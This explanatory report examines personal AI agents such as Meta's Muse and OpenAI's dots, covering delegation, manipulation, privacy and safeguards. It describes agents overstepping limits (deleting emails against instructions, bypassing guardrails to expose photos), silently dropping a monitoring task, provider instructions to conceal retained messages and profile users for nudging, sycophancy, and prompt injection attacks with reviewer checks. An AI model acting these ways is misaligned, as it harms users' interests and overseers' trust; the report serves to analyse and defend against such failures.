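# Personal AI agents: acting for users on privacy, health and money, and the risk that they manipulate them

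## What a personal agent is and how it can fail its user

A personal agent is an AI system that has access to a person's data and accounts and acts for them. It can read email, compare prices, fill in forms and make payments, whereas a chatbot only replies with text. The company that builds or runs the agent is its provider. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), reports that Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have all put agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are among the newest. By August 2026, according to the brief, agents were transacting for "millions of consumers", a phrase that indicates only a rough scale.

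### The parts of an agent

A personal agent is built around a language model, which on its own can only produce text. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article, lists what developers add to the model: planning, which breaks a large goal into smaller tasks; memory, an external store where the agent looks up what it needs; and tools, which are connections to other software such as a search engine or a bank's payment system. To use a tool, the model writes a request, which the surrounding software carries out before returning the result as new text. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes this as a loop in which the agent's actions may change its surroundings and so produce new input. The loop runs until the agent finishes the task, fails, or stops to ask the user.

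An agent becomes personal when the user gives it access to their accounts and permission to act for them. The accounts might include a mailbox, a calendar, a bank and perhaps a hospital portal. Many agents reach outside data and tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The standard now supports a login method that gives limited access without revealing the user's password, but authorisation is still optional, and Genasci Smith and colleagues report that agents routinely get far wider access than any single task requires. Some agents pause for approval before every step, while others run an entire workflow unsupervised. How much approval an agent needs is a design choice, and the consequences do not always fall on the person who made it.

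### One request, followed through

Suppose a user types: find me a cheaper health insurance plan and switch me to it.

The agent first opens the current policy in the user's mailbox, checks the premium on a bank statement and looks up the user's prescriptions to compare drug coverage. The user knows which accounts are connected, but probably not which messages the agent opened.

The agent then infers things the user never told it. It can infer diabetes from a monthly pharmacy charge and a specialist's appointment in the calendar, or money trouble from a run of overdraft fees. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent can piece together health, cognitive decline, financial distress and immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated tasks. The user first loses sight of the process here, because an inference may never appear on the screen, yet it can shape every later step.

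The agent then chooses which options to show the user. It might find forty plans, discard thirty-seven and present three with a short summary of each. If one of the discarded plans was both cheaper and better, the user couldn't tell from what the agent presented. Asking the agent to explain its choice is only a limited help, because the explanation is also generated text, and Kolt treats whether agents accurately report what they "know" as an open scientific question.

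Finally, the agent completes the application, accepts the insurer's terms and cancels the old policy. If it asks for approval first, the user can still approve the chosen plan without checking how the agent chose it. Because the agent presents the user's credentials, it appears to be the user, so the insurer cannot refuse a request that goes beyond what the user delegated.

### The principal-agent problem

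Economists have studied this kind of arrangement between people for decades. One person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), who knows more about the work and may want something different. The principal cannot watch every move without losing the benefit of delegating. An estate agent, for example, may prefer to close a sale this week rather than hold out for a better price.

Kolt applies this to AI agents. Information is unequal because the user cannot easily judge an agent's abilities beforehand or the quality of its work afterwards. The agent's authority is also unclear because instructions are never complete. A request for a cheaper health plan, for example, does not settle whether the user would accept a higher deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurer pays anything) or the loss of a trusted doctor. With human agents, the law fills such gaps through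 implied authority, which covers what the agent can reasonably believe the principal wants. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone told to send a document overnight for up to $100. The agent can probably choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service if the courier looks more reliable. An agent who spends $150 exceeds that authority and may owe the extra $50.

Human agents also have a duty of loyalty, a legal obligation to put the interests of the person they serve, the principal, before their own. An agent who is given $10,000 to buy a hundred widgets and finds them for $9,000 may not keep the difference. Because of this duty, the principal doesn't have to foresee every such temptation and forbid it in advance.

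The usual remedies for disloyalty are pay that rewards good work, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts that any of them carries over well to AI agents. Money may not change how software pursues a goal, very fast or very strange actions are hard to monitor, and it is unclear what it would mean to fine a program. Disloyalty normally comes from an agent's own interests, and Kolt grants that the evidence of self-interest in current AI agents is limited, though growing. But even if the software has no interests of its own, the for-profit company behind it does. Riedl and Desai make the same point against computer science, whose standard picture includes a programmer or user and an agent but leaves out the company that deploys the agent. Because that company can bias the agent, the problem has at least three parties.

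### Four sources of failure

An agent can move its user onto a bad plan in several ways, and the result may look the same to the user in each case.

**The provider instructs the agent to serve another interest.** In a hypothetical case from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user is still under budget and has no reason to complain. Providers are most tempted to do this with a platform agent, meaning a personal agent controlled by a company whose own business gains from what users do. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which dates from May 2026, recommends products based on a customer's shopping history. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that customers do not learn how it weighs their interests against Amazon's margins and advertising ties. They argue from Amazon's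 incentives and do not document a purchase that went wrong.

**Training gives the agent tendencies that nobody asked for.** Developers commonly have people rate a language model's sample answers, then train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. People tend to like agreement and confidence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) connects this training to false confidence and to sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user rather than what is accurate or useful. A sycophantic agent would praise whichever plan the user already preferred. Incomplete goals cause a related problem. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that an AI system will often push whatever its objective omits to an extreme value. An agent that minimises only the insurance premium may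 well find a plan with a deductible the user can't afford.

**An outsider takes control of the agent.** The main method is prompt injection, which means placing text in a web page, email or file that the agent will mistake for an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, with the AI as the target. A price-comparison site might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells any agent to forward the customer's policy documents to a stranger. The attack works because user requests and web pages both reach the model as text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explained in December 2025 that the model has no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and that existing defences try to add one. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.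 They rely on a plausible story, so a filter for suspicious phrases will miss many of them. Much of OpenAI's advice to users is therefore about limiting the damage, by giving the agent only the data that the task needs and avoiding broad orders such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

**The agent makes a mistake.** Two reported mistakes had no obvious beneficiary. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, a security researcher at Meta reported in February 2026 that her agent, built on the open-source system OpenClaw, had deleted emails from her inbox although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait.

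These routes need different fixes. Requiring companies to disclose their commissions does not protect an agent from hidden text on a website. A more capable and more obedient model should make fewer mistakes, but it would also follow a provider's commercial instructions more reliably. The routes can also overlap. Flattery may start as an accident of training, but if the provider notices that it keeps customers subscribing and leaves it in place, it becomes close to a deliberate policy.

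### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

An agent can also do harm without touching an account, by talking the user into a choice. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, define "persuasion" as influence that shapes a belief or action and that a person can, at least in theory, resist. This includes rational persuasion and manipulation but not coercion. The definitions below follow their paper, and the examples apply them to decisions about money and health.

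| Term | How the influence works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | The agent adds up two years of medical bills and shows that a plan with a higher deductible would have saved $900 |
| Manipulation | Exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to weaken the person's decision-making | The agent dwells on a rare cancer until the frightened user buys extra cover |
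| Deception | A special case of manipulation that instils a false belief | The agent states that the cheaper plan excludes the user's doctor, which is untrue |
| Nudging | Arranging the options so that one is easier or more attractive, while the others stay open | The savings form opens with a monthly transfer of $200 already filled in |
| Coercion | Threats or "irresistible incentives" that override the person's will | The agent threatens to cancel the user's existing cover unless the user signs today |

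On this account, manipulation is harmful even when the outcome is good, because it damages the person's ability to decide, which the paper calls a process harm. Rational persuasion doesn't do this damage, but it can still have a bad outcome, as when good arguments for a healthier diet lead someone into an eating disorder. The two mix in real conversations. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise while also shaming the client's body.

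Many philosophers hold that manipulation must be intentional, which is hard to apply to software. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by judging AI output on whether it is likely to change someone's mind by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, which doesn't require establishing the model's intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, builds on that framework but describes manipulation as deliberate. The two papers also differ on nudging. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss it among the mechanisms of persuasion and regard some ways of arranging options as manipulative, such as those that distract from the most relevant facts. Akbulut and colleagues class nudging as related to manipulation but distinct from it.

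A personal agent cannot avoid influencing its user's choices, since any shortlist has to put something first. Steering here means any shift in a user's choice caused by what the agent recommends, omits or emphasises, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Privacy as contextual integrity

When a user has let an agent read everything, there is also the question of what counts as a breach of privacy. The most influential answer comes from Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. Her paper *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) proposed that privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which people share information. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) breaks those norms into five parameters: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type it is, and on what terms it passes (in confidence, say, or by sale).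 A flow of information respects privacy when it conforms to legitimate norms of this kind.

A patient who describes symptoms to a physician in confidence loses no privacy. If the physician passes the same facts to an advertiser or a prospective employer, this violates the patient's privacy because the recipient and the terms have changed. The harm goes beyond that patient, because people who fear such leaks may lie to their doctors or avoid them, and then medicine works less well for everyone. On this view, privacy does not require secrecy, and consent is only one of many possible terms for sharing information.

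A user might share a prescription so that an agent can compare drug coverage. If the agent has a long memory, it could draw on the same prescription a month later while drafting a message to the user's employer, which is not why the user shared it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this contextual migration, in which a system holds information legitimately but wrongly carries it into a setting with different norms.

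Agents also make the theory harder to apply. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that govern raw data are sufficient for what someone infers from it, and inferring a diagnosis from a pharmacy charge raises that question. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent may work in many contexts at once and turn a single instruction into actions across several services, which makes the relevant norms hard to identify in advance. It seems premature to discard the theory for this setting, as the paper reports some would. Nissenbaum gives established norms only a presumption in their favour, and she allows an analyst to judge a new practice by mapping its information flows and asking whose interests, which values and which social purposes it serves.

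The five parameters also make clear, as a consent screen does not, that users can agree to an agent's terms only for themselves. The mailbox a user connects is full of other people's information, such as a sister's test results or the details of a colleague's divorce.

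## Meta's Muse, an assistant that profiles its users and their contacts

Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in the United States on 8 September 2026, can read its user's mailbox and keeps notes on the people in it. Users talk to it in an app, on a website or in WhatsApp. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes an assistant that opens a browser, fills in forms and negotiates for its user, and that keeps working after the user closes the app. It returns to the user when something has changed, or when it needs approval to send an email or buy something.

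Katie Paul of Reuters reported at launch that Muse connects to apps for email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and the smart home, and that users choose which ones. A basic version is free, and heavier use costs $20 or $100 a month. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that people on social media have credited Muse with cancelling forgotten subscriptions and negotiating a lower internet bill. Amazon has blocked Muse from its site.

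On 6 October, TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported that Muse had 4 million users and more than 5 million downloads in its first month. By then it had topped the US App Store. Meta launched Muse first in the US and Canada and had reached Japan and Singapore by mid-November, as TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reported. Muse launched in Britain on 24 November and in the European Union on 7 December, so the current numbers are probably much higher.

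Muse is a clear case of a platform agent. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and Paul describes Muse as part of an attempt to earn money in other ways while the company spends heavily on AI (it forecasts more than $130 billion for chips and other infrastructure this year). Subscriptions would give Meta a reason to please only the user. But Meta expects the free version to be enough for most people, and it is less clear how the company will eventually cover the cost of serving them. In *Meta's new motto*, Fried (2026) calls the company's new emphasis on privacy "a major shift", given how much of its business depends on customer data.

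### The machine around the agent

Meta gives each user a virtual machine, a simulated computer in its cloud. The machine holds Muse, the user's data and the login details for every connected service. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), one of Meta's engineering vice presidents, explains that the machine has two separate zones. Muse runs in one because it has to read web pages and emails that an attacker may have written. The more sensitive services, including the store of login details, run in the other, so Muse can use a password without seeing it.

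A second agent, the Sentinel, must approve each of Muse's actions before it reaches the internet, and for some actions the Sentinel asks the user first. Sheasha says the designers assumed that Muse might be under attack and tried to contain the damage, and acknowledges that it "can and will still make mistakes". Meta pays outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting flaws, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

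Paul saw internal posts, some only days old, by Meta employees who found mistakes while testing Muse before launch. One post described an agent that was asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Another employee asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored other errors and sometimes switched the monitoring off. Someone also praised Muse, calling it "the third participant" on a honeymoon in Indonesia.

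These are single incidents, known only through staff posts, and they can't be used to estimate how often Muse fails. Meta did not respond to Reuters about them. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had held back the release in April to make Muse more secure, and that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, later reported that engineers had also found serious flaws in the isolation of the machines and worked nights and weekends to fix them.

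The virtual machine and the Sentinel are meant to protect users from outsiders and from Muse's own errors. They do much less to protect users if the provider gives Muse instructions that users would object to. The Sentinel checks what the machine sends to the internet, which doesn't include well-timed messages to the user.

### What Meta tells Muse to do

Meta lets users open the files in which Muse keeps its instructions and working notes, which is how TIME was able to read them. Users can also export a copy. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs has said that the company wants people to be able to explore the system. Most consumer software is less open, but TIME doubts that most users know the files exist.

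Every hour, Muse updates a set of pages about the user and the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails. The pages cover how the user met each person, what they have in common, what they have argued about, and "tensions and alliances" within the group. Meta did not dispute this. Its spokesperson said that, to be a helpful assistant, Muse remembers what matters to the user, "including information about others that you choose to share".

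This reply has some merit. An assistant will be better at helping with a dinner party if it knows which guests have stopped speaking to each other. But "choose to share" makes connecting a mailbox sound more deliberate than it is. The user makes one decision about years of correspondence, probably without thinking of any particular friend or message.

**Unspoken goals.** Meta has Muse infer what its users want, including goals they "have not said out loud". In the launch announcement's milder version, Muse makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details the user mentioned only once. The risk is that Muse infers a goal the user doesn't have, or one they had reasons to keep quiet about. It might conclude from a few late-night searches that someone wants to leave their job, then start showing them vacancies. The user would see the vacancies but would have to search the files to find the conclusion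 behind them.

**Nudges.** Muse also identifies which of its prompts to each user work best, and it analyses the day's conversations every night. Meta's instructions to the model include a sample note, which does not describe a real person: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." "Nudge" seems to mean a reminder or suggestion here, whereas in research on persuasion it means an arrangement of options. Even so, the example fairly clearly shows the kind of observation Meta wants Muse to collect.

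Muse's instructions include "strengthen your relationship" with the user, partly by picking up inside jokes and memorable phrases. They also tell Muse "You are not a chatbot" and "You are becoming someone." In voice mode, Meta forbids Muse to call itself "AI" and tells it to avoid mentioning that it lacks emotions or isn't human. TIME prints no reply from Meta on the voice rule. People know what they are installing when they install an AI agent, so the rule need not deceive them outright. It seems more worrying for someone who talks to Muse every evening for a year, because Muse would leave out reminders that might help them keep the relationship in proportion.

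Meta says that no other agent can get into a user's virtual machine. But the instructions also have Muse agents "teach each other through shared lessons", after removing names and other identifying details. According to TIME, a lesson might be about when Muse's nudges are most persuasive. Meta's spokesperson responded that the company uses de-identified lessons to improve the product as a whole, and that the machines do not pass them directly to one another.

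Both statements can be true. Isolation stops one agent from accessing another's machine, but it doesn't stop Meta from collecting what the agents have learned. Removing names protects the individual user, if it works, but a lesson about persuasion is just as useful without them because it applies to other people. Users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models, but a lesson could also reach other users without training, through a change to Muse's instructions, and it is unclear whether the opt-out would cover that.

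When TIME asked about control over the profiles, Meta replied that users can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. This does not necessarily erase the message where the user first revealed the fact. Meta instructs Muse not to mention that the original message may still be visible in the chat, and not to "frame that as something Muse failed to erase".

Keeping the chat history is unremarkable, since most messaging apps do it, and Meta's reply, read literally, covers only what Muse has learned. The instruction not to tell users that their messages remain is harder to defend. Someone might ask Muse to forget a pregnancy or a debt because another person sometimes picks up their phone, and that person could still see the message. Of everything TIME found, this instruction most clearly works against the user, because it withholds a fact that the user needs at that moment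 and would otherwise probably get.

### What Meta's promises cover

Meta's most important assurance is that Muse does not share conversations, or the data in a user's virtual machine, with the company's advertising systems. If Meta keeps to it, a user who tells Muse about a diagnosis will not see advertisements for the drug on Instagram as a result. The promise does not limit what Muse takes in from Instagram, and Meta's own examples take in a good deal. At launch, Muse turned a saved recipe video into a shopping list. For the European release, Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests having it find clothes from the user's saved Reels, Instagram's short videos. A purchase that begins on Instagram and ends in Muse makes Instagram more valuable to sellers, even if no private message reaches the advertising business. The promise also does not cover the separate problem of advertising inside an assistant's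 own answers.

Encryption would protect users better than any promise. In September, Meta announced that it would introduce a "Confidential VM" later in the year, with a key that only the user holds, so that even Meta could not read the contents. TIME reported on 6 October that this option was not yet available, and it appears not to have launched since. When it arrives, it should prevent Meta's staff from looking at a user's profile. But the agent will still have to read the profile to work, and it will still follow instructions that Meta writes, so it could use what the profile records about how best to influence the user to nudge them.

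The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, raised both problems within a month of the launch. EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by its senior counsel Calli Schroeder, reports a suspicion that Muse is one more way for Meta to gather as much personal data as it can. Schroeder also objects to the word "agent", which may lead people to believe, wrongly, that the software has some duty to act in their best interest. Meta's statements about virtual machines, advertising and encryption partly answer the complaint about data but not the one about duty, because they cover who can see the information and not whose interests Muse puts first when using it.

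### Evidence of design, not of harm

TIME's article is good evidence of how Meta designed Muse. Users can open the agent's instructions, which tell it to learn what each user responds to and to keep a record of it. Meta did not contest TIME's account of the profiling.

Nobody has shown that Muse has used such a record against the person it describes. TIME reports no case of Muse talking a user into a bad purchase or a worse insurance plan. Instructions are also weaker evidence than behaviour, because language models follow them imperfectly and Meta can rewrite them at any time. The sample note about 10 pm records when the user responds, which could serve innocent purposes. A user who keeps forgetting to take a tablet at bedtime would want Muse to send reminders at a time when they work. The same note would also help a seller who wants to reach customers when they are tired, and that use would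 be much closer to manipulation.

Harm of this kind would also be hard to notice. The user can't know what they would have done without the suggestion that arrived at 10 pm. Meta could find out more easily, since it runs millions of these agents and could compare users who get the timed nudges with users who don't. Outsiders could run a smaller test by giving the same requests to a Muse that has profiled its user for a month and to a new one, then comparing their recommendations. Until someone makes such a comparison, there isn't enough evidence to say whether Muse manipulates its users.

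The design can also go wrong without a bad motive. If Meta judges a nudge by whether the user responds, Muse will learn to get responses, whether or not they benefit the user. Training chatbots on users' approval has caused a similar problem.

### People who never installed it

Suppose Maya emails a friend that she is leaving her husband and hasn't told her parents. If the friend has connected their mailbox to Muse, it may add the separation to its page on Maya within about an hour, perhaps with a note about family tension.

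In Nissenbaum's framework, the recipient and the terms of sharing have changed since Maya wrote, but the sender, the subject and the type of information have not. Maya was confiding in one person. With the friend's agreement but not Maya's, a company's software now also holds the news and may draw on it whenever it seems useful.

Meta gives all the controls to the friend, who can disconnect the mailbox, open the files, tell Muse to forget, opt out of training and, one day, hold the encryption key. Maya can do none of these things and may not know that the page exists. Krištopaitytė (2026) writes in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that there is "no way to opt out". The article also warns that Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed Muse's memory. That figure counts everyone on Meta's services, so it indicates how far the profiling might reach, not how many people Muse has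 profiled.

Isolation does help Maya in one respect. Ten of her friends might use Muse, and each agent might have a page on her, but no single file combines those pages as long as the machines stay separate. People have always kept diaries and gossiped about their friends, but one company wrote the instructions for all of these pages, and new entries appear every hour even when the user has nothing to record.

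Hardware could let Muse collect data on even more people. In September Meta unveiled Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device for talking to the agent without a phone. In its November article, TechRadar raised always-on microphones and ambient recording as a concern with Meta's new products, mainly on behalf of children, although Meta restricts Muse to adults. That concern would apply to anyone within earshot, including people who have never written to a Muse user.

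### What regulators have done

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has come closest to recognising people like Maya. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), published on launch day, chief executive Paul Arnold wrote that Meta owes both users and "the wider public" a real understanding of what Muse does with their data, and real control over it. If the regulator holds Meta to that, Muse will need some control that a non-user can operate. Meta has agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, but the scheme is voluntary. Faisal (2026), in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*, reported that the competition and financial regulators also issued statements within hours, saying that consumer and financial rules apply to AI agents.

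GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) explains that users in the European Union decide separately what Muse may read for a task, whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models, and whether to approve a particular email or purchase. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *메타 뮤즈, EU 성인에 열렸다…AI 안경엔 ‘몇 달 안에’ 탑재, 요금은 비공개* that the launch came just after a warning from the Irish regulator, and that Meta had not disclosed whether the setting that lets it train on conversations is on by default. The default matters because many people never change it.

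American states have gone furthest. In November Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, opened a multistate investigation and sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information that can come before a lawsuit. Meta has 30 days to respond, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*. The investigation concerns reports that Muse profiled its users and, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), showed some of them other people's bank balances. The second report is only an allegation for now. If true, it would be far more serious than anything TIME found, because it would mean that Muse had failed to keep users' data separate.

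## OpenAI's Dots: permissions, approvals and a separate check before acting

OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Meta released Muse. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists OpenAI's intended uses for them, including scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting and writing software. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and at launch ran on GPT-6 Astra, an existing model. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* notes that less than a day earlier OpenAI had delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

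At first, a dot on a personal account required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Chief executive Sam Altman said this was because dots use a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan.

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* promises users, "You're always in control." The company made the same promise in July 2025 about an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. The promise is harder to keep with a dot, because a dot keeps working when the user isn't there. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes several layers of protection, each for a different kind of failure.

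### What a dot can reach

Users choose which apps to connect. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's figure of "over 4,000 apps" (Reynar's company sells workplace software with a similar purpose). Users also decide how freely a dot may browse. *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (Xcelcor, 2026), a guide based on OpenAI's help pages, recommends the setting "Always ask", which makes the dot ask permission before opening each new site. OpenAI advises against "Always allow".

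Leaving an app unconnected is probably the strongest protection, since a dot can't leak or damage what it can't reach. But connecting a single app can expose many kinds of information. A mailbox contains receipts, medical appointments and perhaps alerts from a bank the user decided not to connect.

The dot browses on OpenAI's computers, so if it downloads a malicious file, the file opens there and not on the user's laptop. This protected workspace does little to prevent harm from actions the dot takes through the user's accounts, because those take effect outside the workspace. For example, if the dot deletes an email, it is deleted from the user's actual email account.

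Since 2 December a dot can also sign in to some websites with a saved login. With the password manager 1Password, the user picks the login, checks the website's address and approves. OpenAI says the model never receives the password, so a malicious web page can't make the model reveal it. This doesn't protect passwords that users paste into the chat.

After the user approves, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, so one approval can cover many later visits. An attacker who gains control of a dot that is signed in to a shopping account does not need the password.

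### Rules and checks before an action

Users can set preferences for what their dot does on its own through what OpenAI calls Custom Rules. For example, a user might let a dot accept meeting invitations from colleagues but require it to ask before replying to a client. As with any instruction to an agent, the user can't foresee every case. A former colleague who is now a client fits both parts of this rule.

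OpenAI also runs a separate check before dots act, similar to the Sentinel's check for Muse. An agent may have read a false but plausible story on a web page, and a reviewer that hasn't followed the story can compare the proposed action with what the user asked for. But a reviewer that reads everything the agent read may be fooled by the same text, and one that sees only the action may lack the context to recognise a bad one. The reviewer can also approve an action that is safe and faithful to the request but rests on a mistake, such as booking the right hotel for the wrong weekend.

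OpenAI also designed dots to ask for the user's approval before a payment or a booking. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that US subscribers can approve purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. For the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, the user has to take over and complete the action. This is a stronger safeguard than a request for approval, because someone who must type in the amount and the recipient is likely to look at them. But many harmful actions involve no payment, such as cancelling an insurance policy or sending a tactless email, and whether a dot asks before taking them may depend on the user's rules.

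Finally, an Activity view lists what the dot is doing and what it has done, and users can open a task to see its steps. Xcelcor suggests checking it once a week. That should be enough to notice a pattern of odd behaviour, but not to stop an individual email before it is sent.

### A refund on a television

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example where several of these layers would matter. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

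To notice the price drop, the dot needs a record of the purchase, most likely from a receipt in a connected mailbox. It also needs the new price, perhaps from one of the store's promotional emails. If it has to visit the store's website for the price and the user has chosen "Always ask", it must stop for permission first, so the cautious setting makes the dot less proactive.

Next the dot reads the policy, which is web text written by someone else and so could contain a prompt injection. The protected workspace limits what a bad file could do, but the dot still has to interpret the policy correctly. If the policy covers price drops within 14 days and the user bought the television 20 days ago, a dot that overlooks the limit will prepare a request that the store rejects, which wastes a little time. If it overlooks that the store pays such refunds only as store credit, the user may end up with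 $300 they can't spend elsewhere.

The dot may then need to sign in to the user's account at the store. The user checks the web address and approves the login, which should expose a fake shop with a similar name. The separate check can compare the proposed request with the order and the user's rules. It might stop a dot from sending the receipt, which shows the user's home address, to an unrelated company. It is less likely to catch the store credit problem, unless it reads the policy again.

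Then the user sees an approval request. If it reads "Claim your $300 refund?", almost everyone will say yes. A better request would quote the line from the policy that sets the deadline and the form of payment, so the user would have something to check. The Activity view would show the steps afterwards.

In this case the stakes are low, and the dot would do something useful that most people never get round to. The layers would work better here than in many other tasks because there is a definite action to examine. If the dot had never mentioned the price drop, there would have been no action to check or approve. The same is true if the dot finds a refund at one store but overlooks a larger one at another.

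### How well the defences work

OpenAI trains its agents to recognise and resist prompt injections, and in 2025 it described monitoring that detects attacks quickly. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI says its protections for dots reduce the risk that hidden instructions cause an unwanted action, "but they do not eliminate it".

That statement is honest, but a user can't tell from it whether attacks succeed one time in ten or one time in ten thousand. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) likewise gives figures for the agent's abilities but not for its safeguards. It reports that the agent scored 68.9% on a test of finding obscure information online and 45.5% on a test of editing spreadsheets. It says only that the safeguards "significantly reduce risk", and it refers readers to a separate document for more about safety. The post also acknowledges that the new product's overall risk was higher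 than its predecessor's, because it had more tools and more users.

A defence that stops 99% of attacks still lets through one in a hundred, and an attacker can send the same email to a million people. The damage also depends on what the dot can reach, so a rate measured on an agent with one connected app would be a poor guide to the damage an agent with twenty could do. The most useful figure would be the share of attacks that get past all the layers and cause harm, because a prompt injection that fools the model can still be stopped at the approval screen.

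Email may also give attackers a new way to reach dots. Keverenge reports that dots will soon have their own addresses, so that users can copy them into conversations. This should be convenient, and it would let other people see that they are dealing with an agent. But unless OpenAI restricts who can write to these addresses, anyone who learns one will be able to send text directly to the dot.

### The inbox that OpenClaw deleted

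Genasci Smith and colleagues report that in February 2026, with no attacker involved, a Meta security researcher's OpenClaw agent deleted her emails after she had told it to wait.

Her instruction was much like a rule that a dot's user might write. The agent was evidently also able to delete, and nothing outside the model stopped it from doing so before she agreed. An instruction in a conversation is only more text for the model to take into account. During a long task, an agent's software may also shorten the earlier conversation to make room, and an instruction to wait can get lost.

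A more reliable approach is to put the control in the software that carries out the model's requests. If that software refuses to delete anything until the user presses a button, it doesn't matter whether the model still has the instruction. The software could also keep deleted emails in a folder for a month so the user can recover any deleted by mistake.

Some of OpenAI's safeguards are controls in the software, such as keeping the password away from the model and giving a dot tools that can read but not write. Asking before a purchase, however, at first depended on training. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT agent "is trained to" request permission. Training makes a model likely to ask but can't guarantee that it will. A payment system that won't release money without the user's approval would be much closer to a guarantee. For persistent agents such as OpenClaw that run inside the company,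 OpenAI combines automatic review with sandboxing (confining an agent's software to a restricted space), a distinct identity for each agent and records of what it does.

The deletion is a single case, reported by the person it happened to, so we can't tell from it how often agents ignore instructions to wait. But she worked in security, which makes it hard to blame the deletion on a naive user.

### How much control approval gives

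In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would keep adjusting how much user oversight ChatGPT agent required, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. Comparing ChatGPT agent with Dots shows how much the required oversight has changed in 17 months.

| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When it works | On tasks that the user starts or schedules | Also between conversations, without a request |
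| Signing in | The user takes over the browser and logs in | The user can approve a saved login |
| Sending email | The user must actively watch | In OpenAI's example, the user approves a finished invoice and the dot sends it |
| Buying something | The agent asks first | The dot asks first |
| Transferring money | The agent refuses | The user takes over and makes the transfer |

Users now spend less time watching the agent and more time approving its requests, which is easy to do carelessly. Suppose a dot asks for approval ten times a day, and one request in 500 is wrong. The user will see a bad request about once every 50 days. By then, many people would have stopped reading each request carefully, because it had felt like a waste of time for weeks. This is approval fatigue, and it affects careful people too, because they learn to pay less attention when the agent is usually right.

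Plus subscribers have had dots for only a few days, so it is too early to know how carefully the wider public reads these requests. OpenAI could track how often users refuse a request and how long they take to answer. A low refusal rate alone would be ambiguous, because users might not be reading the requests or the dot might nearly always be right. A better test would be to recruit volunteers, mix some deliberately wrong requests in with the real ones, and see how many people notice.

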